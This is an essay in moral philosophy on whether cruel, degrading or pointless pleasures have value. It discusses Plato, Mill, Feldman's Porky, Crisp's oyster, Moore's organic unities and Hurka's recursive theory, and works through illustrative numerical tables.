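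A utilitarian who accepts this proposal can no longer count equal gains equally. He also has to decide which interests are illicit before he can work out which outcomes are best, whereas he would normally condemn cruelty because of its outcomes. He could define an illicit interest as an interest in someone's suffering for its own sake. But a reader of Chappell's post raised the examples of pranks on friends and of enjoying an evil-doer's frustration. The sister's satisfaction at spoiling the torturer's afternoon is an example of the second, and it isn't obvious that it should count for nothing. The proposal also violates the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Utilitarians find that principle very natural because they think outcomes are good only by being good for someone.

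If the sadist's pleasure has a weight of 0, it makes the world neither better nor worse, so the weight doesn't explain why switching the pleasure off might seem good. Chappell also mentions the view that it is positively bad when good things happen to bad people. Suppose that a torturer deserves to be miserable, and that the world gets worse by one unit for every unit by which his well-being exceeds what he deserves. If his pleasure raises his well-being by 10 units, it makes the world worse by 10 because it benefits him.

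On this view, the value of a pleasure depends on who feels it, whatever he enjoys. If the torturer goes to a concert that evening and enjoys a string quartet just as much, that pleasure is equally undeserved and so equally bad. If a generous woman with one mean streak deserves to be happy, her delight at a neighbour's broken leg makes the world better. Chappell himself points out that sadists who restrain themselves out of duty may be decent people overall. Anyone who objects more to the torturer's pleasure in torture than to his pleasure in the quartet must be objecting to something besides a lack of desert. Heathwood allows for both objections, suggesting that the value of an outcome depends partly on whether people deserve their well-being, and perhaps also on whether that well-being comes from a base source.

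Utilitarians who accept the view about desert must give up the idea that a gain in well-being always counts in an outcome's favour. They must also accept that hurting a wicked person can improve the world even if it deters nobody. Moore was willing to say this, but utilitarians have generally resisted it.

These views also affect who has a reason to act. Heathwood thinks the terrorist has some reason to go on as he is, because it is good for him, but that other people have a reason to help only if the result would be good for the world. According to Piper, the philosopher Michael Slote goes further and holds that a sadistic pleasure can be a personal good while giving a virtuous person no reason to pursue it. An orthodox utilitarian can't accept either view, since he thinks any gain to anyone gives everyone some reason to bring it about. If he also agrees that the torturer benefits from his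 pleasure, he has to say the sister had some reason to leave the drug in the bottle for the torturer's sake.

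## Pleasure in degrading or pointless things

A torturer's pleasure always has a victim, real or imagined. But someone who enjoys wallowing in filth, or who happily counts blades of grass for forty years, may hurt nobody and wish nobody harm. Few people would call such pleasures evil. Critics usually object that they are worth little or nothing, and that a life with no better pleasures would be a poor one, however much the person enjoyed it.

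This charge is milder than the one about cruelty. Chappell was inclined to be glad when he imagined switching off the sadists' pleasure, but hardly anyone would be glad if the grass-counter lost his enjoyment and went on counting. Some critics think a base pleasure is good, but less good than an equally long and intense pleasure in something richer, such as music. Others think it is worth nothing, and only they have to deny that every pleasure has some value of its own. Because nobody else is involved, the argument is nearly always about what is good for the person who feels the pleasure.

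### From scratching to oysters

The objection that some pleasures are degrading or pointless goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Callicles argues that the pleasant life is one of large appetites, constantly satisfied. Socrates compares this to the life of a plover, a bird known for drinking water and then ejecting it. He asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it all his life, and Callicles says he could. Socrates then asks whether it matters if the man wants to scratch more than his head, and finally asks about the life of a catamite, a contemptuous word for a man who took the passive role in sex. Callicles asks if he isn't ashamed to bring up such things. Socrates replies that the fault lies with anyone who calls people happy whatever they enjoy, without separating good pleasures from bad. Callicles still maintains that the pleasant and the good are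 the same, though he admits he is saying so to stay consistent.

Neither example is a good test. The scratcher's pleasure depends on having an itch, so a hedonist can weigh the discomfort of the itch against the pleasure of relieving it. The example of the catamite embarrasses Callicles because he and Socrates both assume that a catamite's life is shameful, which many readers today would deny. People's sense that a pleasure is degrading can be a local prejudice, so a critic who relies on it should be able to explain what makes the pleasure degrading.

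Plato returned to the subject in the *Philebus*, where Socrates points out that a fool enjoys his foolish opinions and hopes while a wise man enjoys his wisdom, and says that nobody sensible would call these pleasures alike. Protarchus, who is defending hedonism, answers much as Bentham would. He says that the pleasures come from opposite sources but are not themselves opposed, since nothing is more like pleasure than pleasure. Socrates replies that black and white are opposites though both are colours, and asks what good and bad pleasures have in common that makes Protarchus call them all good. The obvious answer is that they are all pleasant. The comparison with colours doesn't rule that out, because two pleasures can differ in many ways and still share the feature that makes them good.

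Later in the dialogue, Socrates offers Protarchus a life of the greatest pleasures without intelligence, memory or true opinion. He could not remember past enjoyment, look forward to more, or know that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus is speechless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, a hedonist can easily avoid the example by insisting that pleasure is conscious, so an oyster aware of nothing has no pleasure. But an animal might feel pleasure without thinking that it was feeling it, and then the example would still challenge hedonism.

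The hedonist should focus instead on Socrates' inference. He assumes that *the* good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing else. Since everyone would prefer pleasure with intelligence to pleasure alone, he concludes that pleasure is not the good. This is an argument against the claim that only pleasure is good in itself, but not against the claim that all pleasure is, because the oyster may lack a great deal and still have pleasures that are good in themselves.

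### Porky, pushpin and a very long life

Philosophers now call this family of objections "the philosophy of swine". The name comes from the charge that hedonism is "a doctrine worthy only of swine", which Mill reported and tried to answer. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, illustrates the objections with two "base" pursuits, bestiality and the mindless game of pushpin. These examples are worth distinguishing because bestiality is disgusting, while pushpin is only silly.

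The standard example of a degrading pleasure is Feldman's character Porky, who lives in a pigsty and gets great pleasure from sexual activity with the pigs. Bramble (2016) quotes the description in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. Porky lives this way happily for many years. He is never hurt, ill, lonely or bored, but he has no human friends, no interesting knowledge and no other pleasures. Bramble thinks Porky's life is clearly low in well-being compared with a normal human one, however long it lasts.

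Porky may be harming the pigs. We can suppose that they don't mind, or give him an equally revolting hobby that involves no animals, but we still have to say what is degrading about it. It can't be the filth, because nobody thinks a biologist degrades herself by spending her life happily studying dung. She is using her mind, though, and Porky isn't. If that is what bothers us, we are objecting to what his life lacks. Heathwood, who accepts that Porky is well off, similarly attributes our reaction to the other scales on which we rank lives, such as dignity and achievement.

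Trivial pleasures don't usually disgust anyone. Pushpin was an extremely simple children's game, and Sobel (2002), in *Varieties of Hedonism*, quotes the slogan for which Bentham is famous: "Quantity of pleasure being equal, pushpin is as good as poetry." Rawls has a stranger example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls was no hedonist, yet he didn't use the man as an objection to anything. He thought that if it really is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, then a good life for him will be one that centres on counting grass. (A later section considers machines with aims as pointless as his.)

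The objection to endless repetition can also apply to pleasures that are neither disgusting nor silly. Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) asks you to imagine that you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was successful, cheerful and popular and died at 77, or that of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel says that the oyster's life can be as long as you like.

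Suppose that Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1. Over his 77 years Haydn gets 77,000 units, so the oyster will have had more pleasure than Haydn once it has lived for more than 77,000 years. This resembles the Coliseum case, in which many small pleasures outweigh one great agony. A hedonist could respond to that case by following Rawls and refusing to add up pleasures and pains across different people. That response doesn't work here, because all the oyster's pleasure occurs within a single life.

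### What else might be wrong with these lives

A hedonist can agree that Porky, the grass-counter and the oyster have poor lives if he can trace this to a shortage of pleasure. The simplest explanation is that base pleasures take up time that could go to better ones, such as friendship and music. Bramble adds that these other pleasures are greater than they seem. He distinguishes how noticeable a pleasure is from how pleasurable it is. A massage feels good in a definite part of the body, starts suddenly, and may feel even better if we concentrate on the pleasure. The pleasure of a friendship or a long novel builds slowly, spreads through our whole experience, and depends on our thinking about the friend or the story, so there may be much more of it than we notice. Bramble borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who describes living with a whining refrigerator and realizing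 how unpleasant the noise was only when it stopped.

The refrigerator example shows that we can overlook a feeling, but the overlooked part of friendship could still be small. Choi argues in *Avoiding the Swine* that if the slow pleasures really were greater, people would want them more, but instead they crave sex and drugs. This argument isn't decisive either, because a strong craving may be a poor sign of a strong pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia entry mentions experiments on rats in which wanting and liking appear to be separate processes.

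We can avoid all these problems by stipulating that Porky's pleasures, noticed and unnoticed, add up to exactly as much as a very happy musician's. If no human body could produce that much pleasure in a pigsty, we can imagine Porky with a different body. The grass-counter is an even clearer case because he can't enjoy anything else, so his counting doesn't take the place of any better pleasure. Most people would still choose the musician's life over Porky's or the grass-counter's.

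Repeated pleasures usually fade, but this doesn't explain Porky's case or the oyster's. Feldman stipulates that Porky is never bored, and the oyster's pleasure stays the same by hypothesis. Bramble therefore makes the bolder claim that a purely repeated pleasure adds nothing in itself to the value of a person's life, even if it feels as good as ever. Heathwood suggested to him that Porky could vary his activities by moving to new farms and other animals. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasure, whereas each friendship or great film brings a pleasure unlike any other.

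This deals with the oyster, but it has some odd consequences. If every moment in the warm bath is the same, the oyster gets all the value it will ever get almost at once, and living another million years does it no good. Bramble considers a woman, Mary, who enjoys her coffee every morning. He says that her pleasure may differ subtly from day to day, and that even an unvarying pleasure can refresh her and so lead to new ones. But suppose Mary dies of a stroke just after finishing a cup that gave her exactly the same pleasure as a thousand others. On Bramble's view that last cup was worth nothing to her, which is very hard to believe. It is also unclear what he should say about pain. Either her hundredth identical migraine does her no harm in itself, or he has to explain why repetition cancels the value of pleasure but not the harm of pain.

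Bramble's claim is also a problem for anyone defending the value of *all* pleasure. He calls himself a hedonist because he thinks a person's pleasures and pains determine how well her life goes. But he defends hedonism against the Porky case by holding that a great many pleasures have no value in themselves for the person who feels them, which is what the critics of base pleasure were saying.

A hedonist might say instead that base pleasures damage people. Mill compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily without nourishment, and someone who spends years at pushpin may lose the ability to enjoy poetry. The worry is reasonable, but it can also be a way of refusing to believe what people report about themselves. Law describes a documentary about women who perform in hard-core pornographic films. Its director felt certain that one woman couldn't really enjoy her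 work and looked for a troubled childhood or a sense of humiliation. When he found neither, he wondered what the work must be doing to her. Law suspects that people who already think an activity is bad tend to assume that only a damaged person could like it.

We can test all these explanations at once by imagining two people who each have an hour to live. One spends it playing pushpin and the other reading poetry, and they enjoy themselves equally. Neither has time to get bored, to lose any abilities, or to benefit later from having read the poems, and neither would have enjoyed the other's pastime. Some people will still think that the reader had the better hour, but the preference seems faint compared with our preference for Haydn over the oyster. Gregory (2015), in a handbook chapter also called *Hedonism*, says that much of the preference for poetry may come from its effects, since it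 can expand the mind in ways that bring more pleasure later. He finds comparisons between whole lives harder for a hedonist to dismiss. He thinks that when parents hope their child won't have a severe cognitive disorder, they hope so partly for the child's sake, and not only because of how the child will feel.

### Whole lives and single pleasures

Law thinks it is a mistake to argue from the value of a whole life to the value of a single pleasure. His examples are scratching, which Socrates also used, and throwing a screwed-up piece of paper into a bin from across the room. A life made up of such pleasures would not be a good one, but it doesn't follow that each of them contributes nothing to the life of the person who feels it.

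Law checks this with the test he used on his two sadists. Smith and Jones have identical lives, except that Smith gets a moment's pleasure from something trivial and Jones doesn't. Law thinks Smith is slightly better off, whether their lives are rich and successful or wretched. He therefore rejects the philosopher Robert Adams's view that only enjoyment of the excellent adds to a person's well-being.

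We can apply the same method to Porky by comparing him with a second Porky rather than with a musician. The second Porky does all the same things in the same sty but gets no pleasure from them, and he is surely worse off. So the original example gives us no reason to think that Porky's pleasures are worthless. It suggests that many other things matter in a life, or that some pleasures matter more than others.

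One objection is that Law's method makes it too easy to find value. The Internet Encyclopedia entry warns that when two lives differ only in that one contains more of something, people treat the extra as a bonus and choose it in case it is worth having. They might do so for an extra pebble on Smith's windowsill. We can avoid this problem by attaching a drawback to the bonus. Suppose Smith could have the pleasure of hitting the bin only by putting up with a very slight itch. If it is sensible to accept the itch for the pleasure, the pleasure must be worth something to him. Some people might say they would rather not, but people often put up with similar discomfort when they play silly games in the cold.

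Gregory quotes Haybron's remark that he gets pleasure from a cheeseburger but is plainly not happier for it. This might also count against Law, because if a pleasure can leave someone no happier, perhaps it can also leave him no better off. But by "happier" Haybron seems to mean something more lasting than the enjoyment of food. A person can be no happier after lunch than before it and still have had a better lunch hour than if he had eaten a dry biscuit.

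Law's comparison shows at most that a trivial pleasure is worth more than no pleasure. It doesn't show that hitting the bin is worth as much as an equal pleasure from a string quartet, since Smith might gain something from either but more from the quartet. So a critic can accept everything Law says about the bin and still reject Bentham's slogan about pushpin.

### Mill's appeal to quality

Mill wanted to remain a hedonist and reject the slogan. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he argued that it would be absurd to value pleasures by quantity alone, since we consider quality as well when we value anything else. To find out which of two pleasures is higher in quality, he proposed asking people who know both. If they would put up with more discontent to have one of them, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. On this view no quantity of warm-bath pleasure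 could make up for the loss of Haydn's.

This test is hard to apply to Porky because very few people know both his pleasures and Haydn's. Mill also dismissed judges who preferred lower pleasures, saying they must lack experience of the higher ones or have lost the capacity for them, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence against him. Sobel reports a further problem noticed by Elizabeth Anderson, who would not give up reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, nor chocolate for any amount of fiction. By Mill's test, each would have to be a higher pleasure than the other.

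Mill's critics doubted that a hedonist could use the test even if it worked. F. H. Bradley, an Oxford philosopher of the generation after Mill, argued that "higher" means nothing unless it means a greater quantity of pleasure or refers to something outside pleasure. If Mill goes outside pleasure, Bradley said, he has abandoned hedonism. Moore agreed, because he thought that anyone who values pleasures for their quality must believe that something besides pleasure, which only some pleasures have, is also good as an end.

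In reply, Fletcher compares two people who get pleasure of the same intensity (10) and duration (20), one from reading Plato and the other from skimming stones. A quantitative hedonist has to value the two pleasures equally. A qualitative hedonist can value the pleasure of reading Plato more highly, without having to give any value to reading Plato itself. If neither person enjoys the activity, there is no pleasure to rank by quality, and neither situation contains anything of value.

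Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Multiply intensity by duration to get a quantity of 200 for each pleasure, and give reading Plato a quality of 3 and skimming stones a quality of 1. Everything then depends on whether we multiply the quantity by the quality or add them together:

| | Quantity | Quality | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Plato with pleasure | 200 | 3 | 600 | 203 |
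| Skimming stones with pleasure | 200 | 1 | 200 | 201 |
| Reading Plato without pleasure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Skimming stones without pleasure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we add quality to pleasure, joyless reading is worth something, and Bradley and Moore are right that Mill has accepted a second good besides pleasure. If we multiply them, only pleasures have value, and quality affects how much. Gregory compares this to a telephone that is the only thing making noise in his office. How much noise it makes depends on other things, such as how many students have the number, but those things make no noise in the office themselves. Fletcher seems clearly right on this point, and qualitative hedonism is consistent.

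But multiplying by quality does not solve the problem of the oyster. If Haydn's pleasures have a hundred times the quality of the oyster's, the oyster needs 7.7 million years to catch up instead of 77,000, and the angel can offer it a life that long. To rule this out, Mill needs his stronger claim that no amount of a lower pleasure could equal a higher one.

He also needs a reason for thinking that quality matters. It is easy to see why a stronger or longer pleasure is better, but Fletcher finds quality much more mysterious, since the pleasures Mill calls higher don't seem to feel superior. He agrees with Feldman that it isn't enough to say that quality gives us the answer we wanted about Plato and the stones. Crisp used to worry that if nobility can make a pleasure more valuable, a noble experience might have value without being pleasant. Multiplying makes it consistent to deny this, but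 doesn't explain why nobility should matter only when someone is enjoying himself.

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp tries to explain why quality matters without making it a separate value. A woman drinks cold lemonade on a hot day and has also just read *Pride and Prejudice*. She enjoyed the coolness and sweetness of the drink, and the wit, syntax and characters of the novel. She may say that however long she went on drinking lemonade, she would never enjoy it as much as she enjoyed the book. For Crisp, quality matters because it affects how much she enjoys the experience. But Bentham could agree that she gains more from the novel if she enjoys it more, and dispute only the claim that no amount of lemonade could add up to as much. Crisp's explanation also doesn't apply to Fletcher's example, in which the two people enjoy themselves equally.

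Crisp also describes an angel who offers to change your desires so that you would want the oyster's experiences intensely, even knowing what Haydn's were like. Crisp held at the time that to enjoy an experience is to want it because of how it feels, so on this view the oyster's life would become hugely enjoyable. He accepts that it would then be the better life for you. He suggests that we resist this because we judge by our present desires, and because we think creating music is valuable whether or not anyone enjoys it.

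A hedonist who wants quality to count even between equally enjoyable experiences has to say where the quality lies. Gregory describes two options. The quality may lie in the experience, so that reading Plato is better because of something about what it is like. In that case, if the grass-counter's experience were exactly like a mathematician's delight in a proof, his pleasure would be just as good as hers. Or the quality may lie in the object of the pleasure, so that hers is better because proofs are worth more than totals of grass. Gregory's example is a man who enjoys owning a Ferrari. If the worth of his pleasure depends on the worth of Ferraris, he could feel exactly the same whether it was doing him a great deal of good or hardly any. Hedonists who took this second option would have to give up the view that nothing can affect how well someone's life is going without affecting how it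 feels, and many people become hedonists because they hold that view.

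## Theories on which the object changes the pleasure's value

Few hedonists think that an object's worth affects the worth of the pleasure taken in it, but many other philosophers do. They disagree about how the object affects the pleasure's value, so it helps to treat each theory as a rule for assigning a value to a pleasure given its object.

In a simple case from *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman 2015), John is pleased at Mary's pain. Suppose that John's pleasure has a strength of 50 and that Mary's pain has a value of −100. (The figures in this section are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to measure these things.) Mary's pain is bad on every theory, so the dispute is about the value of John's pleasure. A plain hedonist values it at +50. The simplest alternative is to multiply the 50 by a number that reflects how fit the object is to be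 enjoyed. A multiplier of 0.1 gives +5, so John's pleasure is good but much less good than an innocent one. A multiplier of 0 makes it worthless, and a multiplier of −1 makes it bad, at −50.

Except where well-being is mentioned, the question is how John's pleasure affects the value of the world. Zimmerman thinks it makes the world worse, but he points out that John may still be better off for it.

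### A bad whole with a good part

Moore reached a negative value without using a multiplier. According to his principle of organic unities, we find what a whole is worth by adding up the parts and then adding a further amount that belongs only to the combination. If John's pleasure is a part worth +50, and the combination of that pleasure with the thought of Mary's pain is worth −100, the result is −50. (Moore thought that pleasure on its own was worth very little, so he would have started from much less than +50.)

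Moore needed the further amount because he understood "intrinsic" strictly, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes as an innovation. On the strict reading, a pleasure can't lose value because of what accompanies it, so he had to locate the badness of cruelty elsewhere.

Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who took up Moore's principle, saw that we can't explain the case by saying that John's pleasure is good but Mary's pain outweighs it. As Zimmerman explains, John may be wrong about Mary. If she isn't in pain, no pain outweighs his pleasure, but his malice is still bad. Chisholm therefore said that the whole "defeats" the goodness of the pleasure. In Zimmerman's terms, the whole may mitigate that goodness (leaving a smaller good), nullify it, or invert it into an evil. With our multipliers, these would be +5, 0 and −50 respectively.

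Chisholm also drew on the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who defined the good as what it is correct to love. On this definition, someone who delights in a bad thing has an incorrect emotion, much as someone who accepts a falsehood has an incorrect belief. Brentano thought such delight was still good as pleasure, though bad as an incorrect emotion. His account at least suggests why the combination of pleasure and a bad object is bad, whereas Moore relied on our seeing that it is.

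### Changing the value of the part

Moore kept the pleasure's value fixed and denied that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to keep the sum and let the pleasure's value change, arguing that even a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context. John's pleasure would then itself be bad, worth −50 here, although an equally strong pleasure in a concert would be worth +50.

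Dancy bases his argument on the link between values and reasons. *Two kinds of holism about values* appeals to the same link to defend Moore, and adds that Dancy's approach multiplies values needlessly, since each thing needs a new value in each context. But Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, points out that both approaches can always produce the same total. A total of −50 can be reached as 50 − 100, as on Moore's approach, or assigned directly, as on Dancy's. So we can't decide between them by asking whether the scene would be better if John's pleasure were stronger or absent, since such questions compare only totals.

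Zimmerman rejects both approaches. He distinguishes John's being pleased from John's being pleased at Mary's pain, and says that the first state occurs in virtue of the second. Similarly, a ball is coloured in virtue of being red, and nobody would value its being coloured first and then add the value of its being red. According to Massin's *On pleasures*, Zimmerman has argued since 1980 that pleasure has no actual value apart from its object. It is good or bad only to the extent that it is appropriate or inappropriate to that object. On this view, the good in malicious pleasure is merely "virtual", so the pleasure never had an actual value of +50 for the whole to defeat.

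This is close to what Broad said about malice, and it suits an attitudinal theory of pleasure. It fits less well with the felt-quality theory, on which pleasantness is a real feature of John's experience that a concertgoer's experience might also have. Zimmerman could reply that a real feature needn't have value of its own, but he would then have to explain what is good about a pleasure that isn't about anything, such as a vague feeling of well-being on waking up.

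### Loving evil as a further evil

Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, has developed Brentano's idea in the most detail. In Hiller's (2012) *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, a simplified version of Hurka's theory begins with two rules, that pleasure is good and that pain is evil. It then adds four rules about attitudes:

- Pleasure in something good is good.
- Pleasure in something evil is evil.
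- Pain at something good is evil.
- Pain at something evil is good.

We can apply these rules to their own results. If Kate is amused by John's delight, she is enjoying something evil, so her amusement is evil too.

John's pleasure is good because it is pleasure and evil because he takes it in something evil. On Hurka's theory, its value is therefore 50 minus a penalty whose size we have to decide. Hurka argues that a virtuous attitude always has less value than its object. Compassion can't be as good as the suffering is bad, or we would have no reason to prefer a world without either. He says this about virtue, but a similar limit seems right for vice. Without one, John's enjoyment could be worse than Mary's agony, and a rescuer who could stop only one of them might have to stop the enjoyment.

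If the limit applies, the penalty must be less than 100. Suppose an attitude has half the value of its object, a proportion Hurka considers. The penalty is then 50, and John's pleasure is worth 0. If Mary has only stubbed her toe, and her pain is worth −4, the penalty is 2 and the same pleasure is worth +48. This may be why we object so much less to someone who laughs when a stranger slips on the ice.

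However, the limit is hard to reconcile with Moore's judgement that more delight always makes cruelty worse. For Moore to be right, the penalty has to grow faster than the pleasure. Suppose the penalty is one and a half times the pleasure, but can't go above 100. A pleasure of 50 is then worth −25, and a pleasure of 60 is worth −30. Once the pleasure passes about 67, the penalty stays at 100, so any further pleasure raises the total value. A pleasure of 80 is worth −20, and a pleasure of 150 is worth +50, which means that a torturer's pleasure improves the world if it is great enough. To avoid this, a defender of Moore's judgement must either drop the limit for vice or deny that cruel pleasure has any value as pleasure.

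Hurka's theory also does not lower the value of pointless pleasures. Hurka (1997), *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue*, holds that loving something neither good nor evil is itself neither good nor evil. The pleasure Rawls's grass-counter takes in counting is therefore worth as much as any other simple pleasure of the same strength. Hurka could criticise him only for a lack of proportion. If he loved lawns far more than his own children, his attitudes taken together would be bad, a vice Hurka calls fetishism.

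### Worthy objects and excellent ones

Feldman's version of hedonism is closer to a simple multiplier. *Pleasure and the Good Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on his theory a pleasure's value depends on how intensely a person is pleased about something, not on the intensity of any sensation. In the version Feldman calls Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, the value also depends on how far the object deserves to be an object of pleasure, regardless of whether the person deserves to be happy. A saint's pleasure in Mary's pain would therefore count for less, while John's pleasure in a string quartet would count in full.

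Law reports that Feldman doesn't argue for this version and only wants to show that a hedonist could hold it. A hedonist who held it could agree with critics that Porky, happy in his pigsty, doesn't have a good life. They would still have to choose the multipliers, and choosing −1 rather than 0.1 turns a small good into a considerable evil.

Robert Adams, as Law notes, places the value in excellent activity, provided that the person enjoys it, whereas Feldman places it in enjoyment, provided that its object is worth enjoying. Adams's view resembles the "hybrid" theories discussed in Hurka's *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019), on which a person's good is a whole that combines something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. If we multiply excellence by enjoyment, John's enjoyment of Mary's pain gets a value of 0, because nothing about her pain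 is excellent. Adams may want the value to be negative, since he says that pleasure in others' misfortunes is "bad in a way that diminishes the excellence of our lives".

Adams's view seems to imply that many harmless pleasures are worthless too. He answers that people enjoy excellent things more often than we might think, since physical pleasure is normally an enjoyment of healthy life, which he considers an excellence. This is plausible for a swimmer on a cold morning. But suppose a dying woman enjoys a sip of water. She isn't enjoying her health, yet hardly anyone would call her pleasure worthless. Adams could say that she is enjoying what remains of her health, or that relief is excellent in its own way, but then it is hard to think of an ordinary pleasure that isn't enjoyment of something excellent.

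### Pleasure as a felt evaluation

The object may also matter because a pleasure can be mistaken. In *Hedonism Reconsidered — Again*, Szutta, Sikora and colleagues (2025) adopt the philosopher Bennett Helm's view that pleasures and pains are felt evaluations. The pain of a broken leg makes a person aware that something is wrong with his body, and the pleasure of seeing an old friend makes him aware that she is dear to him. Such feelings can mislead us, as our senses can. Szutta and colleagues compare pleasure to a treasure map, which is useless if there is no treasure in the places it marks.

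If this is right, John's delight is a favourable evaluation of Mary's pain, and it is false. A useless map is worth 0, so the comparison supports a multiplier of 0. A negative value requires the further claim that mistaking evil for good is bad in itself. That claim would also explain why greater delight is worse, since the more delighted John is, the better he takes Mary's pain to be, and so the bigger his mistake.

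But a pleasure can be mistaken about the facts or about what is good. Szutta and colleagues describe an inventor who is overjoyed because he imagines that he has saved the world from ecological disaster and found true love. They deny that this is desirable well-being, and think it would usually be better for him to know the truth and be miserable, since he could then try to improve his life. The inventor is wrong only about the facts, since saving the world would be good, while John may know all the facts and still be wrong about what is good. If both kinds of mistake reduced a pleasure's value in the same way, we would have to treat the inventor's pleasure like the sadist's. A defender of felt evaluations can avoid this by treating errors about value as worse than errors about fact, but he needs a reason to do so. The comparison with maps doesn't provide one, because a map is equally useless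 whatever kind of error it contains.

The comparison also does not show that John's pleasure is worth nothing. Szutta and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to eat ice cream just for pleasure, and they leave open whether pleasure has some value beyond its use in tracking other goods. If it does, John's pleasure may have that value too, however badly it misleads him.

### Comparing the rules

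Many people would not remove the pleasure of Smart's deluded sadist but would gladly replace it with an equally strong innocent one. The table below shows which rules support these judgments for John's pleasure of 50, and what happens if his pleasure doubles. It assumes that any penalty disappears along with the pleasure, and that an innocent pleasure of 50 is worth +50.

| Rule | Pleasure of 50 | Pleasure of 100 | Remove the 50? | Replace the 50? |
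|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hedonism | +50 | +100 | No | Makes no difference |
| Multiplier of 0.1 | +5 | +10 | No | Yes |
| Multiplier of 0 | 0 | 0 | Makes no difference | Yes |
| Multiplier of −1 | −50 | −100 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | +20 | +70 | No | Yes |
| Penalty of 1.5 times the pleasure | −25 | −50 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty of the pleasure squared, divided by 100 | +25 | 0 | No | Yes |

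Moore and Broad thought that keener enjoyment makes things worse. This is true only if the pleasure has a negative multiplier or a penalty that grows faster than the pleasure. Moore's own calculation also needs one of these, because if the badness of the combination stayed at −100, doubling John's pleasure would raise the total from −50 to 0.

If every increase in cruel pleasure makes things worse, starting from none, then removing the pleasure makes things better. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Moore about keener enjoyment but wouldn't take away the sadist's pleasure. The last rule in the table is one way to avoid it. The penalty starts small and grows quickly, so a faint cruel pleasure is slightly good, more enjoyment makes things worse once the pleasure passes 50, and the pleasure as a whole becomes bad above 100. This rule is consistent, and it may describe how people feel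 about a dentist who slightly enjoys a patient's pain and a torturer who delights in a victim's. But nobody seems to have defended it, and it is hard to see why cruelty should begin to matter only when someone enjoys it a lot.

Hurka's theory suggests a better explanation. He counts desiring and pursuing evil as vices, as well as enjoying it. Suppose John's pleasure is worth 50 in itself, his wish for Mary to suffer carries a penalty of 40, and enjoying her suffering carries a further penalty of 20. His state of mind is then worth 50 − 40 − 20 = −10. The pleasure, with its penalty, contributes +30, so if we remove only the pleasure, the wish remains and the total falls to −40. If he has the same wish but gets his pleasure from a concert instead, the total rises to +10. So we should replace his pleasure but not simply remove it, even though his state of mind is bad. Someone who is horrified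 by the sadist but sees no point in taking away his fun may be responding mostly to the wish.

### Does the pleasure stay good?

Hurka finds evidence in how we treat our friends that a bad whole can have good parts and a good whole can have bad ones. We sometimes keep bad news from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising with us. This makes sense only if their compassionate pain would still be bad as pain, however good it was as compassion. If so, it would be neat to treat pleasure the same way and say that John's cruel pleasure is still good as pleasure.

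We can test this with the reverse case. A spiteful old man is dying, and his nurse learns that the man's lifelong rival has gone bankrupt and is beyond help. Some people will think it would be a kindness to tell the old man, although they may be ashamed of thinking so. But calling it a kindness means only that the news would be good for *him*.

Massin agrees with Goldstein and Noah Lemos that malicious pleasures are bad because they are good. Although Stuart Rachels's *Hedonic Value* defends the value of pleasures taken in bad objects, Massin quotes him as saying elsewhere that this argument ends in a standoff. A critic can reply that he denounces the villain's pleasure because the villain enjoys it, and that this is also why the pleasure isn't good. Rachels seems to be right. Even Goldstein thinks a malicious wish is evil when it brings no pleasure, so an attitude can be bad without benefiting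 anyone.

Massin and Zimmerman disagree less than this suggests. Zimmerman grants that a wicked man can benefit, and Massin thinks the value of a pleasure is always its value for the person who has it. On this view, the +50 counts toward John's well-being but not toward the value of the world.

Hurka also has a logical argument against saying that cruel pleasure isn't good even as pleasure. As Hiller presents it, Alice enjoys something, her pleasure pains Bob because he envies her, and Carol enjoys Bob's pain. To say that Carol's pleasure isn't good, we have to amend the first rule to something like "pleasure is good unless it is taken in something evil". We can't apply the amended rule to Carol until we know whether Bob's pain is evil. But his pain is evil as envy only if Alice's pleasure is good, and we need the amended rule to find that out. So we seem to need the rule's result before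 we can apply it.

Hiller replies that we should apply the basic rule only to pleasures that aren't about anything, or are about something neutral, and use the rules about attitudes for the rest. If Alice is enjoying a warm bath, her pleasure is good. Bob's envy of her pleasure is therefore evil, and so is Carol's delight in his envy. We start at the innermost attitude and work outwards, so the reasoning would be circular only if Alice's pleasure were about Bob's envy or Carol's delight. This answers Hurka's argument, but it shows only that someone can consistently deny that cruel pleasure has any good in it, not that the denial is true.

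### Counting Mary's pain twice

A hedonist may object that these theories count Mary's pain twice, once for her and again when they lower the value of John's pleasure because of it. But Mary's pain and the penalty on John's pleasure can each occur without the other. With a multiplier of −1, the total is −100 if Mary suffers and nobody notices, −50 if she is only acting and John enjoys what he thinks is her pain, and −150 if she really suffers and he enjoys it. The penalty may still depend on how much pain John thinks she is in, just as a court can fine a thief more for stealing more without counting the victim's loss twice.

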